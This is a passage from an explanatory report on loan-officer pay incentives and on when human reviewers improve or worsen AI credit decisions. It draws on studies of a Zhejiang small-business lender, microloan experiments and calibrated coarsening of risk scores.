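The American pilot gives limited support to this case. Officers worked faster, and fewer approved applicants withdrew. But the officers did not find more applicants, probably because approving more of the existing ones was easier. A year may also be too short for an officer to build contacts.

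### Clawbacks and pay for quality

A *clawback* lets an employer take back pay if a loan later goes bad. It is a weak deterrent to risky lending if the officer only has to return the commission on the defaulted loan. If an officer earns $40 per loan, the officer keeps the $40 when the borrower repays and ends up with nothing when the borrower defaults. Refusing the loan also brings nothing, so the officer never loses money by approving it, however risky the borrower is.

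An officer's incentives match the bank's only if the officer's gains and losses are in the same proportion as the bank's. The bank breaks even on loans with a one-in-six risk of default. An officer who earns $40 on a good loan breaks even at the same risk only if a default costs them $200 on top of the returned commission. Few employees would accept such a contract, since a handful of defaults could wipe out a month's bonuses. The bank could instead pay the officer about $33 for each refusal, which would remove the temptation to approve everyone but would cost more and do nothing to encourage sales.

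*Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking* (Cole, Kanz and Klapper, 2012) tested contracts like these on experienced loan officers in India. The officers made over 14,000 decisions on real past applications under different pay schemes. Compared with a mild scheme that paid only for loans that performed, paying for volume led officers to approve more loans and worse ones, and reduced profit per loan by up to 5% of the median loan size. A scheme that rewarded good loans and penalised bad ones made officers examine applications more carefully and raised profit by up to 3.5% of the median loan size, with only a small drop in lending.

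Delay weakened the effect. When the officers had to wait three months for their money, they put 5% to 14% less effort into screening. A real loan can take years to go bad, so delay would presumably weaken a real quality bonus more. Cole and colleagues also gave some officers money at the start that they could lose by approving bad loans, much like a clawback. Those officers worked harder and lent more cautiously, but profits improved only moderately.

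In a result relevant to the German bank, officers with a volume incentive rated the same applications as up to 0.3 standard deviations safer, even though the ratings did not affect their pay. They inflated their assessments of both the borrower's character and financial ratios. Cole and colleagues suggest that people dislike believing that a loan they want to approve is bad. If so, threatening to punish lies will not be enough, because some officers believe their own figures.

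Two of the three lenders already tied some pay to quality, but this didn't solve the problem. According to Indarte, the car lender's underwriters received about $41 per contract plus a quarterly payment based on their portfolio's performance. The American bank withheld the bonus from officers if reviewers judged more than 5% of their approvals unsatisfactory. But a reviewer who reads the file afterwards sees the hard information, which looked fine, and misses the warning sign, which was something the owner had said or would have said if asked.

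### Separating the sale from the decision

A bank can also keep paying officers to sell but give the final decision to someone who earns nothing from the sale. Tobias Berg, who also worked on the study of repeated entries, examined this arrangement in *Playing the devil's advocate* (2014), using about 76,000 mortgage applications to a major European bank from 2008 to 2011. Loan officers had incentives based on volume and could approve safer applications alone. A risk manager on a fixed salary decided the riskier ones, and the bank blamed risk management if too many loans defaulted.

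Involving a risk manager reduced defaults by more than half. Among loans with fairly good ratings in the first part of the period, 5.3% of those just below the threshold for a risk manager's review defaulted, compared with 1.8% of those above it, even though the loans above it were riskier. In May 2009 the bank extended review to more combinations of rating and loan size, and defaults fell only in those groups.

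The risk managers never spoke to the borrowers. They read the documents and contacted the officer by phone or email. One rejected a loan for an old house because nobody had budgeted for the repairs it clearly needed. The officer could have noticed this too but had an incentive not to. The risk manager's main advantage here was probably a different incentive rather than better information, which is encouraging for banks whose analysts have little information that the model lacks.

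Halving defaults, however, does not necessarily make a review worthwhile. The risk managers refused about 20% of the applications they saw. Suppose 5 of 100 applicants would default. To halve the default rate among the 80 who are approved, the managers must refuse 3 of the 5, along with 17 people who would have repaid. If a default loses the bank $5,000 and a repaid loan earns it $1,000, the bank saves $15,000 and gives up $17,000. Mortgage losses differ from those in this example, and some of the improvement may have come from officers who stopped submitting weak cases. But Berg measured defaults, which don't show how many good borrowers the managers turned away.

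A second decision-maker also needs some independence. Defaults rose at the American bank even though the branch manager, who had no share in the officers' commission, sat on the committee that approved each loan. This may be because branch managers worked beside the officers and depended on them for information, while the European risk managers all worked in one city.

Separating sales from review does not protect the data the review depends on. Officers at the mortgage bank still entered the data that determined whether a risk manager saw the application, and Berg had to adjust for those who changed their entries to avoid review. A bank can reduce such changes by keeping every version of an application, showing the reviewer any change that moved the application across a cut-off, and having someone without a sales target check the figures before the bank pays out the loan.

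The EU's Consumer Credit Directive may leave a gap. It bans pay per approval for staff who assess creditworthiness, but a bank could argue that the ban doesn't cover an officer who only types in figures, because the system makes the assessment. The records of 242,011 applications suggest that such an officer can still influence the result.

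## A Chinese lender that put loan officers back after its AI

The car lender's experiment contained no overrides, but loan officers at a small-business lender in China's Zhejiang province make the final decision after seeing an AI's recommendation. In *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) used the company's records to estimate when the officers' changes to the AI's recommendations made or lost money. They also looked for signs of sales pressure and distrust of the AI.

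### From people to AI and back

The company opened in December 2015 and lends to small-business owners, who typically need several hundred thousand yuan. From 2016 to 2020, loan officers assessed every borrower. In 2021 the company let an AI make all its lending decisions. In mid-2023 it hired new officers and gave them the final decision on loans.

The lender brought loan officers back because its AI was rejecting so many applicants that the company struggled to grow, not because the AI was making too many bad loans. The rejections were high because Chinese regulators had capped interest rates, so the AI could no longer offset a high risk by charging more. The new officers were there largely to find good loans among the AI's rejections, so their job included overriding the AI to approve loans.

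A customer officer, who recruits borrowers, helps the applicant with the form. The AI then examines more than 20,000 variables, including central bank credit records and the applicant's spending. It relies partly on XGBoost, a method that builds many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. The AI recommends approval or rejection and suggests an amount, an interest rate and a term, even for applicants it recommends rejecting.

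The company assigns each file to a loan officer at random, so officers cannot choose applicants they know or avoid difficult ones. The officer meets the applicant and the customer officer online for about 30 minutes and then decides on all the terms. Approved applicants get a credit line, which they draw on about four times on average.

### What the officers changed

The company approved about 28,000 loans in 2024. Chen and colleagues removed those that were still running and those with missing data, which left 18,490 loans approved by 24 officers. On average, the officers were more generous than the AI in every respect:

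| | AI's recommendation | Officer's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | 126,947 yuan | 161,846 yuan |
| Interest rate | 18.15% | 14.51% |
| Term | 16.6 months | 24.6 months |

These averages combine very different changes for individual borrowers. A quarter of them got at least five times the amount the AI had suggested, while another quarter got at least 10% less. The officers' amounts varied only about half as much as the AI's, so people for whom the AI had suggested very different amounts tended to get similar sums.

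The AI had recommended rejecting 60.9% of the loans that the officers approved. The share of all its recommendations that officers overrode can't be calculated, because the data contain no applications that officers rejected. Suppose the AI recommends approving 200 of 1,000 applications, and officers approve 195 of those and 304 of the other 800. Then the AI recommended rejecting 61% of the approved loans, but the officers overrode only 31% of its recommendations. If the AI instead recommends approving 400, and officers approve 350 of those and 545 of the other 600, the share among approved loans is still 61%, but the officers overrode almost 60% of the recommendations.

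The missing rejections are also likely to make soft information look more valuable than it is, according to Liu's *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, a set of slides discussing the study. Liu points out that officers may approve an applicant because they have heard something favourable. If the story is unconvincing, the officer rejects the applicant and the case never enters the data. The company could help by counting the applicants whom the AI approved and an officer rejected. Liu would worry little if they made up less than 5%, but much more if they made up 20% or 30%.

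Those applicants also matter because they are the high-side overrides, the kind that made money for the original reviewer at the invented bank in the first section. Overrides towards approval lost money there. The Chinese data cover only the approvals.

### Measuring what an officer adds

For each loan, Chen and colleagues first calculate a profit:

**profit = present value of payments and recoveries − amount lent**

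To get the present value, they discount later payments at Shibor, the rate at which banks in Shanghai lend to one another. They then estimate what the same loan would have earned on the AI's terms and compare the two:

**profit deviation = 100 × (officer's profit − AI's estimated profit) / amount the borrower drew**

In a worked example, the AI recommends a credit limit of 100,000 yuan at 15.8% interest, and the officer approves 200,000 yuan at 13.8%. The borrower draws 100,000 yuan on 1 January 2024 and repays it by mid-December with about 6,890 yuan in interest. After discounting, the officer's profit is 5,933 yuan.

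Estimating the AI's profit requires more assumptions. The researchers assume a borrower with half the limit would have drawn half as much, so they use a loan of 50,000 yuan. They halve each repayment of principal and calculate interest at the AI's rate, less the same discount the borrower actually received. This gives a profit of 3,491 yuan. The deviation is (5,933 − 3,491)/100,000, or 2.44%.

The officer wins here only by lending more. Each yuan lent on the officer's terms earned 5.93%, while each yuan on the AI's terms would have earned 6.98%. If m and a stand for these two returns, and r is the AI's amount divided by the officer's, then

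**profit deviation = m − r·a**

which in the example is 5.93 − 0.5 × 6.98. An officer who doubles a loan that the borrower repays will therefore usually get a positive score, even at a lower interest rate. When Chen and colleagues examined which changes in terms drove the deviation, the change in amount accounted for 89% of what their regression could explain, and the change in interest rate for less than 6%.

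The example also depends heavily on the assumption about how much the borrower would have drawn on the AI's terms. The borrower took 100,000 yuan, which the AI's limit would have allowed. If they had taken the same sum on those terms, the AI's profit would have been about 6,982 yuan and the deviation about −1.05%, so the officer's contribution would have been a loss instead of a gain.

### Why the average changed sign

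In the 2025 version of *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, the average deviation was −0.495%, so the officers seemed to lose the company money. In the 2026 revision (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), it was +0.209%. The loans and the officers' decisions were the same, but the researchers had changed their assumptions about the loans the AI recommended rejecting.

In 2025 they assumed that these borrowers would have paid the interest rate the AI had suggested. This was often very high, and the researchers themselves doubted that borrowers would have accepted it. In 2026 they assumed instead that the company would have lent the money at the average rate of the previous month's loans. This lowered the average rate in the AI's hypothetical portfolio from 18.15% to 16.39%:

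| | 2025 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Officers' average profit per loan | 13,153 yuan | 13,153 yuan |
| AI's estimated profit per loan | 13,377 yuan | 12,109 yuan |
| Average deviation | −0.495% | +0.209% |
| Loans with a positive deviation | 52% | 57% |

At about 770 loans per officer, an average officer would have cost the company about 172,000 yuan under the 2025 assumption and made it about 804,000 yuan under the 2026 assumption. Neither figure includes the officer's pay.

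The newer assumption is more sensible, since a company cannot collect interest from an applicant it rejects. But it still oddly combines an average interest rate from other loans with the rejected applicant's own repayments, so if that applicant defaulted, the imaginary replacement loan defaults as well.

It also assumes that the company had somewhere else to lend the money. The company had brought officers back because the AI was rejecting too many people, which suggests that good alternatives were scarce. If the money would otherwise have sat in the interbank market, its profit under the study's formula would have been about zero. The officers should then be credited with the entire profit or loss on each loan to an applicant the AI had rejected. Since most borrowers repaid, the officers' average contribution could be much larger than either version reports.

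The variation between loans is more informative than the average. In the 2025 version, the deviation ranged from −27% to +11% after the researchers trimmed extreme values. Officers' decisions typically gained or lost a little, but some were very expensive.

### What the officers learned from applicants

Officers write comments to justify their decisions, and Chen and colleagues used the comments to find loans in which soft information played a part. Some comments described a business's prospects, while others explained a lawsuit or an unusual cash flow, or recorded that a relative would help with repayments. In one case, the son of a borrower in food processing was willing to share the interest payments.

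The table gives the 2026 estimates for soft information and the other factors the researchers studied. An effect of +0.46 means that the officer's decision added 460 yuan more per 100,000 drawn than on comparable loans without that factor. The standard deviation, a measure of how much results typically vary between loans, was 6.164 points. The last column comes from a stricter test, which assumes that borrowers would have drawn the same amount on the AI's terms wherever its limit allowed.

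| Factor | Effect, in points | Share of a standard deviation | Effect in the stricter test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long comment | +0.37 | 5.9% | +0.17 |
| Business prospects | +0.22 | 3.5% | +0.10 |
| Family support | +0.46 | 7.5% | +0.13 |
| Lawsuit or cash flow explained | +0.44 | 7.1% | +0.18 |
| Referral by a client or acquaintance | +0.22 | 3.6% | +0.14 |
| Officer and borrower share a hometown | −1.00 | 16.2% | −0.89 |
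| Customer officer in a remote area | −0.60 | 9.7% | −0.41 |
| Officer behind colleagues on approvals | −0.70 | 11.4% | −0.41 |
| Borrower has loans elsewhere | −1.47 | 23.8% | −0.57 |
| Officer requests documents the AI has processed | −0.48 | 7.8% | −0.12 |
| Peak hours | −0.23 | 3.8% | −0.10 |
| Days around national holidays | −0.39 | 6.2% | −0.02 |

All the soft-information effects are positive but small. In the stricter test, which also includes all the factors at once, the effects of long comments, business prospects and family support could easily be due to chance. Chen and colleagues say that the results are weaker but their conclusions are unchanged. That is a fair description of the results for hometown ties and the other agency problems, but it overstates the evidence for soft information.

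A positive effect also does not prove that officers used the information well. Suppose an officer doubles the size of every loan the AI recommends and keeps the interest rate the same. Borrowers with supportive families return 6% on the money lent, and the others return 4%. The deviation is then 3% for the first group and 2% for the second. Family support appears to make the officer's judgment more valuable, even though the officer treated everyone the same.

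The best evidence for soft information concerns lawsuits. In the 2025 version of Chen and colleagues' paper, an explanation for a lawsuit was associated with a gain of 1.07 points among loans the AI had recommended rejecting, where an explanation should help most. Among loans it had recommended approving, the gain was only 0.16 points, which could be chance. In two cases that closely resemble the nurse's, one officer noted that an applicant had been in legal disputes but had proved that all of them were settled, and another found that the applicant was the plaintiff.

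As with the German application forms, better questions could replace some of the loan officers' work. The lender could ask every applicant with a lawsuit for proof of settlement.

### Hometown ties and the screen in the meeting room

Among the agency problems, officers did worst with borrowers from their own province, which the study counts as a hometown tie. Only about 5% of loans involved such a tie. Hometown ties matter in Chinese business and politics, and Chen and colleagues expected them to make officers more lenient, for instance by charging less. An officer might also know more about businesses at home and judge them better, but on average any such advantage didn't outweigh the leniency.

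The result for remote areas concerns the customer officers who bring in the applications. The company expects loan officers to judge how reliable these colleagues are, which is harder from a distance. Customer officers have their own reason to please applicants. They suggested an interest rate for 69% of the approved loans, and it was usually lower than the rate the loan officer chose. In the 2025 version, decisions were also less profitable when the loan officer set a rate at or below the suggested one. The researchers suspected a personal connection between the two employees, but the loan officer may have found the suggested rate reasonable.

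The sales pressure came from the company, which displayed every loan officer's approvals in real time on a large screen in their meeting room. Officers who approved more loans were also likely to receive a larger bonus. The study counts an officer as behind if their approvals so far that day are below the average for all officers over the same hours in the previous week. More than half of the loans were handled by officers who were behind at the time, so being behind does not necessarily mean that an officer felt pressed.

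An officer could also fall behind after a run of difficult applications and then make poorer decisions because they are tired. Still, the effect is about as large as any Chen and colleagues found for agency problems other than hometown ties, and it holds under the stricter test. In the 2025 version, approvals in the last working hour on Fridays also did worse, which would be consistent with officers trying to meet a weekly target.

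When Chen and colleagues looked only at loans that were not in default, the effect of an officer being behind was −0.68 points, about the same as in the full sample (−0.64, with all factors included). The effect of hometown ties also barely changed. Approving people who will not repay therefore cannot explain the losses on these loans. Officers may instead have given these customers needlessly low rates, or paid too little attention to how much they could profitably lend. A bank that tracks only defaults would miss these mistakes.

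### Signs of distrust

The slides for the 2026 version illustrate distrust with a remark that more than ten years' experience gives people "better judgement than the model". Distrust is harder to observe than a person's hometown, so Chen and colleagues looked for two signs of it in the records.

The researchers looked at loans to borrowers who already owed money elsewhere, because an AI should be better at analysing complicated debts. Officers' decisions did much worse on these loans than on others. But the 2025 version used the same variable to measure complexity, under the heading of cognitive constraints. The variable describes the borrower, so it cannot show whether the officer rejected the AI's analysis or failed to understand the debts.

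The other sign was an officer asking for hard information that the AI had already processed. This is closer to distrust, since an officer who accepts the AI's reading of a bank statement has little reason to ask for the statement again. But it could also be diligence. In the nurse's case, a careful analyst would want to see the settlement letter even if the model had already counted the court judgment. An officer might also ask for documents because a distant customer officer had prepared the application badly.

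The figures are consistent with this innocent explanation. A request was associated with a loss of 0.48 points when considered alone. When the researchers also accounted for soft information and agency problems, the loss fell to 0.20 points and could have been due to chance. The study therefore gives only weak evidence that distrust did harm. The evidence would be more convincing if the company had asked officers how much they trusted each recommendation before they saw the outcome, or had recorded whether the documents contained anything new.

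Fatigue had smaller effects. Officers did slightly worse between 10 and 11 in the morning and between 4 and 5 in the afternoon, when they approved the most loans, and around national holidays. They start work at eight, and many stay on after a free dinner at five. The company could easily act on these findings by spreading interviews more evenly over the day, but the stricter test makes them uncertain too.

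Together, these factors explained only about 3% of the variation between loans in the 2025 version's regression, so the company could not use them to tell in advance which overrides to trust. The two versions use partly different factors, so the more credible results are those that appear in both, such as the effects of family support, hometown ties, being behind colleagues and debts elsewhere. With only 24 officers, the usual statistical tests may make some effects look more certain than they are.

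### The reform of July 2024

At first, the company paid officers a fixed salary and a bonus but had no formal policy for evaluating them. On 1 July 2024 it introduced one that gave equal weight to the number of loans an officer approved and the default rate on the officer's loans from the previous 12 months.

Chen and colleagues compared the two halves of the year. These are the effects that changed, in points of profit deviation:

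| Factor | January–June | July–December |
|---|---|---|
| Business prospects | +0.02 | +0.47 |
| Family support | +0.20 | +0.79 |
| Hometown tie | −1.57 | −0.31 |
| Remote customer officer | −0.88 | −0.20 |
| Officer behind colleagues | −0.60 | −0.94 |
| Borrower has loans elsewhere | −1.32 | −1.72 |
| Requests for processed documents | −0.35 | −0.74 |
| Peak hours | 0.00 | −0.60 |

Soft information became more valuable, and the losses from hometown ties and remote customer officers mostly disappeared. An officer who will be judged on defaults has reason to ask harder questions and avoid doing favours. The result was better than in the American bank's commission pilot, where officers stopped using what they learned in interviews.

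But being behind colleagues did more harm than before. The new policy still counted approvals, and officers could see their count on the screen every day, while defaults would appear only months later. In the experiment in India, a three-month delay weakened the effect of incentives, which suggests why the more immediate measure might influence officers more. If so, the company could take down the screen at no cost.

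Officers also lost more on complicated borrowers and during busy hours. Chen and colleagues think the policy made decisions more demanding, so tiredness hurt performance more. One possible reason document requests did more harm is that officers who feared blame for defaults asked for paperwork to protect themselves. The company may also have wanted these requests, if the documents led officers to reject bad loans. Those rejected cases would be missing from the data, so the measured harm would leave out this benefit.

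The comparison cannot show that the new policy caused all these changes. Every officer moved to it on the same day, so no group remained on the old terms. The company also separated departments at about the same time, which could have weakened personal ties. By the second half of the year, officers also had more experience with the AI. And because the sample contains only loans that had ended, it probably leaves out more of the long loans from those later months.

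The table shows how strongly each factor mattered, but not whether officers' decisions became more profitable overall. A company considering a similar policy would want to know that, and how many good applicants officers turned away, since the half of their evaluation based on defaults could make them too cautious.

### Loans that went bad

Chen and colleagues calculate the AI's profit by assuming that a borrower would have been as likely to default on the AI's loan terms as on the officer's. Liu calls this the most troubling assumption in the study. It implies that a loan's size, length and interest rate do not affect whether the borrower repays, which is hard to believe when officers sometimes lent five times the amount the AI recommended.

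Suppose the AI recommends 50,000 yuan and the officer lends 150,000. The borrower cannot manage the larger debt and repays only 60% of it, so the company loses 60,000 yuan. The study's method would assume the same 60% repayment on the AI's smaller loan, which gives a loss of 20,000 yuan and a deviation of −27%. But if the borrower would have repaid the smaller loan, earning the company 3,000 yuan, the true deviation is −42%. The method understates the officer's effect because it leaves out the default that the larger loan caused.

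The assumption can also be unfair to officers. If an officer cuts the interest rate and this lets the borrower keep up with payments, the study assumes the borrower would also have kept up at the AI's higher rate. So the error can favour either side, and it is largest on the loans where an officer's judgment mattered most.

Chen and colleagues respond that their results hold among the 15,513 loans that were not in default (84% of the sample), where the assumption matters less. This check makes the findings on hometown ties and being behind colleagues fairly robust. But it excludes the loans that would show whether officers can recognise a borrower who will default.

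Strong debt collection obscures this further. The company recovers most overdue money, and few loans end with lost principal, so a badly judged loan can look almost as profitable as a good one. The profit formula adds to the problem by leaving out what the company spends on collection. It also leaves out any harm to borrowers whom the company presses to pay debts they should never have taken on. Liu suggests measuring more direct outcomes, such as how many days late a borrower paid, and estimating how the risk of late payment changes with a loan's terms.

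### How officers handled the figures without an AI

In *Assessing Human Information Processing in Lending Decisions*, Liu (2020) had already studied a similar problem at another Chinese small-business lender. The study covered 28 officers who worked there between 2011 and 2015, when the lender had no algorithm to rate borrowers. All borrowers paid an effective rate of 24% to 25%, so once officers accepted an applicant, their main choice was how much to lend. They saw 70 items of hard information and could phone the borrower, family members or coworkers.

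This lender also assigned applications at random, so officers who usually made larger loans served the same kinds of borrowers as stricter officers. Liu could therefore compare these officers to estimate how loan size itself affected repayment. The Zhejiang company's random assignment would allow the same comparison, although 24 officers might be too few for a precise estimate.

Liu trained a model on past loans to predict repayment. For each month, Liu reassigned the amounts that officers had lent so that the safest borrowers got the largest loans, but never more than they had requested. On loans not used in training, this would have raised profit from 15.6% to 21.5% of the money lent, an increase of 38%. Using a simple linear regression instead would have yielded only 13.5%, less than the officers earned. The first model did better because it accounted for combinations of facts. For example,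 a borrower's education might matter more in one industry than in another.

The officers used far less of the available information. Liu counted each category of an answer as a separate variable, which made 205 in all. The model found 147 of them useful for predicting repayment, while individual officers relied on between 25 and 56. When Liu sorted borrowers into ten equal groups by quality, officers placed 74% of them more than one group away from where the model put them, and 22% more than five groups away. A random order would give about 72% and 20%. (Liu inferred the officers' order from how much they lent relative to what each borrower had requested, so it is only a rough guide to their opinions.)

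Officers also overreacted to striking bad news, such as a large fall in cash flow, and lent these borrowers too little. Experience did not correct this and may have made it worse, so long experience is a weak reason to overrule a model. The officers' bonuses depended on loan revenue, but a wish to lend more does not explain the errors, because officers also gave good borrowers loans that were too small.

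Yet the same bad news led officers to find out more. To measure soft information, Liu trained a separate model to imitate each officer's use of the hard information and looked at what it could not predict:

**soft information = actual loan size − size predicted from the officer's use of hard information**

This remainder also included moods and mistakes, but it predicted which loans would be profitable. The prediction was stronger for borrowers with striking bad news, and officers spent 13% more time on those borrowers. An officer who saw a sudden drop in cash flow misjudged the number but had a good reason to call the borrower and ask about the drop.

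The Zhejiang officers should be able to avoid the first mistake, since their AI has already analysed the figures. Yet they often set loan amounts far from its recommendation, and they did badly with borrowers who had several debts, even though a borrower's debts are mainly hard information. Unlike Liu's remainder, their written comments at least identify what they learned from the applicant. A company could use such comments to limit what officers change. For example, it could let them override a rejection when they have an explanation for a lawsuit, but keep the AI's amount unless they can say why it is wrong.

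Liu instead tried giving the final decision to a model trained on loans handled by the officers who were best at gathering soft information. The model learned some of what those officers knew through related hard facts. It made better decisions than either the officers or the original model, but people still had to make the phone calls it learned from.

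## A microloan company that tested when disagreeing with the algorithm helps

The Zhejiang records show which of the officers' changes made money, but not how a lender could get more of the profitable ones. One fairly cheap option is to change what the reviewer sees. *The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) tested this with evaluators at a microloan company who decided on loans with an algorithm's help.

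### Four versions of the same job

The evaluators first judged each application on their own. They then saw the algorithm's recommendation and made the final decision. The researchers could therefore compare the evaluator's initial judgment, the algorithm's recommendation and the final decision.

The researchers formed four groups by varying how much the evaluators knew about the applicant and whether the recommendation came with the factors the algorithm had weighed most heavily. They scored the final decisions on both correct approvals and correct refusals, so an evaluator could not do well just by refusing nearly everyone.

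In all four groups, the final decisions were better than those of the evaluators or the algorithm alone, according to the journal editors' *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*. This is unusual, since the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed mostly found that humans and algorithms together did worse than the better of the two alone. Tian Lu, one of the researchers, said in Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) that following the algorithm was sensible in most cases. The gain came from a fairly small number of cases in which evaluators corrected the algorithm's mistakes.

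*To Rehumanize A Dehumanized Process*, Lu's summary of his research, reports that showing evaluators the algorithm's reasons increased the gain when they had a lot of information about the applicant and reduced it when they had little.

### Why contradictory reasons are useful

Suppose an algorithm recommends refusing a loan and lists two main reasons. One is a large existing debt, which counts against the applicant, but the other is a long record of repaying such debts on time, which counts in favour. An evaluator who sees both has something specific to check. Wang and colleagues call this inconsistency self-contradiction. Evaluators disagreed with the algorithm more often when they noticed it, and these disagreements were more likely to improve the decision.

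Contradictions might point to errors because, when there are many points on both sides, a small mistake in weighing them can reverse the recommendation. For example, a model might subtract the points against each applicant from the points in favour and recommend approval if the total is above zero. Applicant A has 0.2 points in favour and 0.3 against. Applicant B has 2.0 in favour and 2.1 against. Both total −0.1, so the model recommends refusing both, and an evaluator who sees only the totals cannot tell them apart. If the model has overstated the points against by 10%, A's correct total is about −0.07 and the refusal stands, but B's is about +0.09 and the recommendation was wrong.

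Software could also measure such conflicts, and a lender could use them to decide which applications to escalate or to improve the model. Spotting a contradiction takes only a critical reading of the algorithm's reasons, whereas the best evidence for human judgment in Zhejiang came from facts the AI did not have, such as the explanation for a lawsuit.

According to Lu, showing evaluators the algorithm's reasons did not substantially increase how often they disagreed with it, but made their overrides more selective. In a hypothetical example, an algorithm gets 100 of 1,000 recommendations wrong. Its reasons conflict in 60 cases, and it is wrong in 36 of those. Overriding 60 recommendations at random would, on average, correct 6 errors and introduce 54, while overriding the 60 with conflicting reasons would correct 36 and introduce 24.

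If the second evaluator becomes more suspicious and overrides another 100 recommendations at random, they correct about 7 more errors but replace about 93 correct recommendations with wrong decisions, which turns a net gain of 12 correct decisions into a net loss of 74. Wang and colleagues found a nonlinear relationship of this general kind, in which excessive disagreement made the final decisions worse.

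Evaluators also disagreed with the algorithm more when their way of deciding differed from its own, but the extra disagreement did not improve the results. That weakens the common argument that human review helps because people think differently from machines. A second view is useful only if the reviewer can tell which view is right in each case.

The corrections reduced wrongful rejections without a statistically significant rise in wrongful approvals, and Lu says they did not come from generally looser standards. The test could still have missed a small rise that would matter to the lender. With the costs used earlier, two extra defaults cancel the profit from ten good applicants whom the algorithm would have refused.

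### When reasons mislead

Reasons may have reduced the gain in that group because an evaluator with few facts has little else in the file to check them against. *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It* (Wan, Belo and colleagues, 2024) describes another way explanations can do harm. In a field experiment, counsellors at a public employment service used a model's predictions. The researchers argue that when a model relies on a feature in a way that conflicts with what a person believes, an explanation can draw attention to that feature and away from other relevant ones. A loan evaluator surprised that the model counted a recent change of address might dispute that point and overlook the missed payments.

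An explanation can also simply persuade people, as it did the clinicians in the antidepressant experiment mentioned earlier. The evaluators in the microloan experiment had some protection because they committed to a judgment before seeing the algorithm's. Since all four groups did this, the experiment cannot show how much it helped. A bank that displayed the algorithm's reasons without first asking evaluators for their own judgment might get a different result.

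### More facts and reasons together

Lu and Zhang had studied the same two factors in *1 + 1 > 2?* (2025), a two-stage field experiment with a large Asian microloan company. Evaluators saw either 12 common facts about each applicant, such as income and home ownership, or about 70. The additional facts included applicants' online shopping, phone use, purchases of alcohol and gaming cards, and how often they visited places such as malls and hospitals.

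The researchers started from the theory that people think either quickly and automatically or slowly and deliberately. They expected a harder task to encourage slow thinking, and the AI's reasons to serve as an example to learn from. W. P. Carey School of Business' *Better together* (2025) gives these default rates:

| Who decided | Loans that defaulted |
|---|---|
| People, before the company used AI | 12.8% |
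| People with about 70 facts | 10.6% |
| AI alone with about 70 facts | 5.2% |
| People with the AI, its reasons and about 70 facts | 3.1% |

Evaluators did not improve on the AI's results when they had only the larger set of facts or only the AI's reasons. When they had both, they began to connect facts they had previously overlooked with the ones the AI had highlighted, and some of these connections corrected the AI's mistakes. For example, the AI relied heavily on online gaming as a sign of creditworthiness, and evaluators who saw this could check what else in the file supported it.

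As with the mortgage risk managers, the lower default rate could partly come from turning down people who would have repaid. Lu and Zhang report that predictions became more accurate, so this is less likely to be the whole explanation.

The two microloan experiments support each other, but Lu and Zhang worked on both, and both concern small loans. An evaluator of mortgages or business loans would have to check different facts and wait much longer for the outcome.

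Rich information can also become less useful. In a later experiment described in Lu's summary, 59 professional evaluators assessed 1,000 microloan applications, and the researchers varied the share of applications written with a large language model's help. When the share was 15–30%, evaluators made better decisions about qualified borrowers. At 60–75%, the applications were so similar in style that they revealed less about the applicants. The evaluators made less effort and became more cautious, and the loans they approved performed worse.

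### Hiding part of the score

Giving a reviewer less information can also improve decisions. Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, replaced an exact risk score with a message that an applicant was above or below a threshold. They tested this on 149 US loan specialists with an average of 12 years' experience.

The specialists saw simplified versions of real applications to the lender Home Credit, with facts such as income, loan amount, time in the current job and three credit scores. After ten practice decisions, each specialist made ten decisions with each of five displays, in random order. One display had no AI, and another showed the AI's estimate of the chance that the applicant would repay on time. The other three showed only whether the estimate was above a threshold of 30%, 50% or 70%. Specialists earned 10 cents for each correct decision, whether it was an approval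 or a refusal.

The AI had access to everything the specialists saw, and their own opinions did not help to predict repayment once its estimate was known. They would have done best to follow it every time, but they gave their own opinions too much weight. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) reports that radiologists make a similar mistake, giving AI predictions too little weight and treating them as independent of what the radiologists have seen themselves. A loan specialist who worries about an applicant's debts, and then sees a low score that already reflects those debts, may likewise count them twice.

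A simplified version of the theory shows how hiding detail can help. Suppose a specialist combines the two opinions like this and approves if the result is above 50%:

**belief = ½ × AI's estimate + ½ × own estimate**

Suppose also that the average chance of repaying is 80% for applicants above the 50% threshold and 25% for those below it. A specialist who sees only the message has to use these averages instead of the exact estimate.

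| Own estimate | AI's estimate | Belief with exact score | Belief with message | Right decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 58% | 49%, refuse | 60%, approve | Approve |
| 65% | 42% | 53.5%, approve | 45%, refuse | Refuse |
| 90% | 5% | 47.5%, refuse | 57.5%, approve | Refuse |

In the first two cases, the message makes a weak recommendation look stronger, and the specialist follows it. In the third, it makes a very strong warning look weaker, and the specialist ignores it. Hiding the score therefore pays only if cases like the first two are more common than cases like the third. In the experiment they were:

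| Display | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| No AI | 67.8% |
| Exact estimate | 69.8% |
| Above or below 30% | 68.8% |
| Above or below 50% | 73.8% |
| Above or below 70% | 66.6% |

The 50% threshold mainly reduced wrongful rejections, especially when specialists were unsure. It also saved about three seconds per application compared with the exact estimate. The other two thresholds did about as badly as having no AI, so simplicity alone does not explain the benefit.

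Dreyfuss and Hoong derived the 50% threshold before the experiment. Moving a threshold changes which applicants get a favourable message, and it can also change how willing people are to follow the message. If the second effect is small, and the people who follow are fairly typical, the best threshold is close to the one a lender would use if it had only the AI's estimate:

**threshold = loss on a bad loan / (loss on a bad loan + profit on a good loan)**

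The experiment rewarded correct approvals and correct rejections equally, so the threshold for approving a loan is a 50% chance of repayment. A lender that loses $5,000 on a bad loan and earns $1,000 on a good one would need a threshold of about 83%, and would make expensive mistakes if it used 50%.

Even with the best display, the specialists were less accurate than the AI alone, which would have been right 82% of the time. The message reduced the accuracy lost to human review from about 12 percentage points to 8, but a lender that cared only about accuracy would still have removed the reviewer. Dreyfuss and Hoong reply that legal liability often prevents this.

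The effect also varied between people. Compared with having no AI, the 50% threshold raised men's accuracy by 9.5 points and women's by 2.6, although both started at about the same level. Specialists with less experience started lower and gained more. Dreyfuss and Hoong predict, from a model of the specialists' past decisions, that choosing a threshold for each person would add another 2.5 points. They also cite an experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky in which coarser information did not help people check facts, so the method probably does not suit every task.

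### A reviewer who knows something the AI does not

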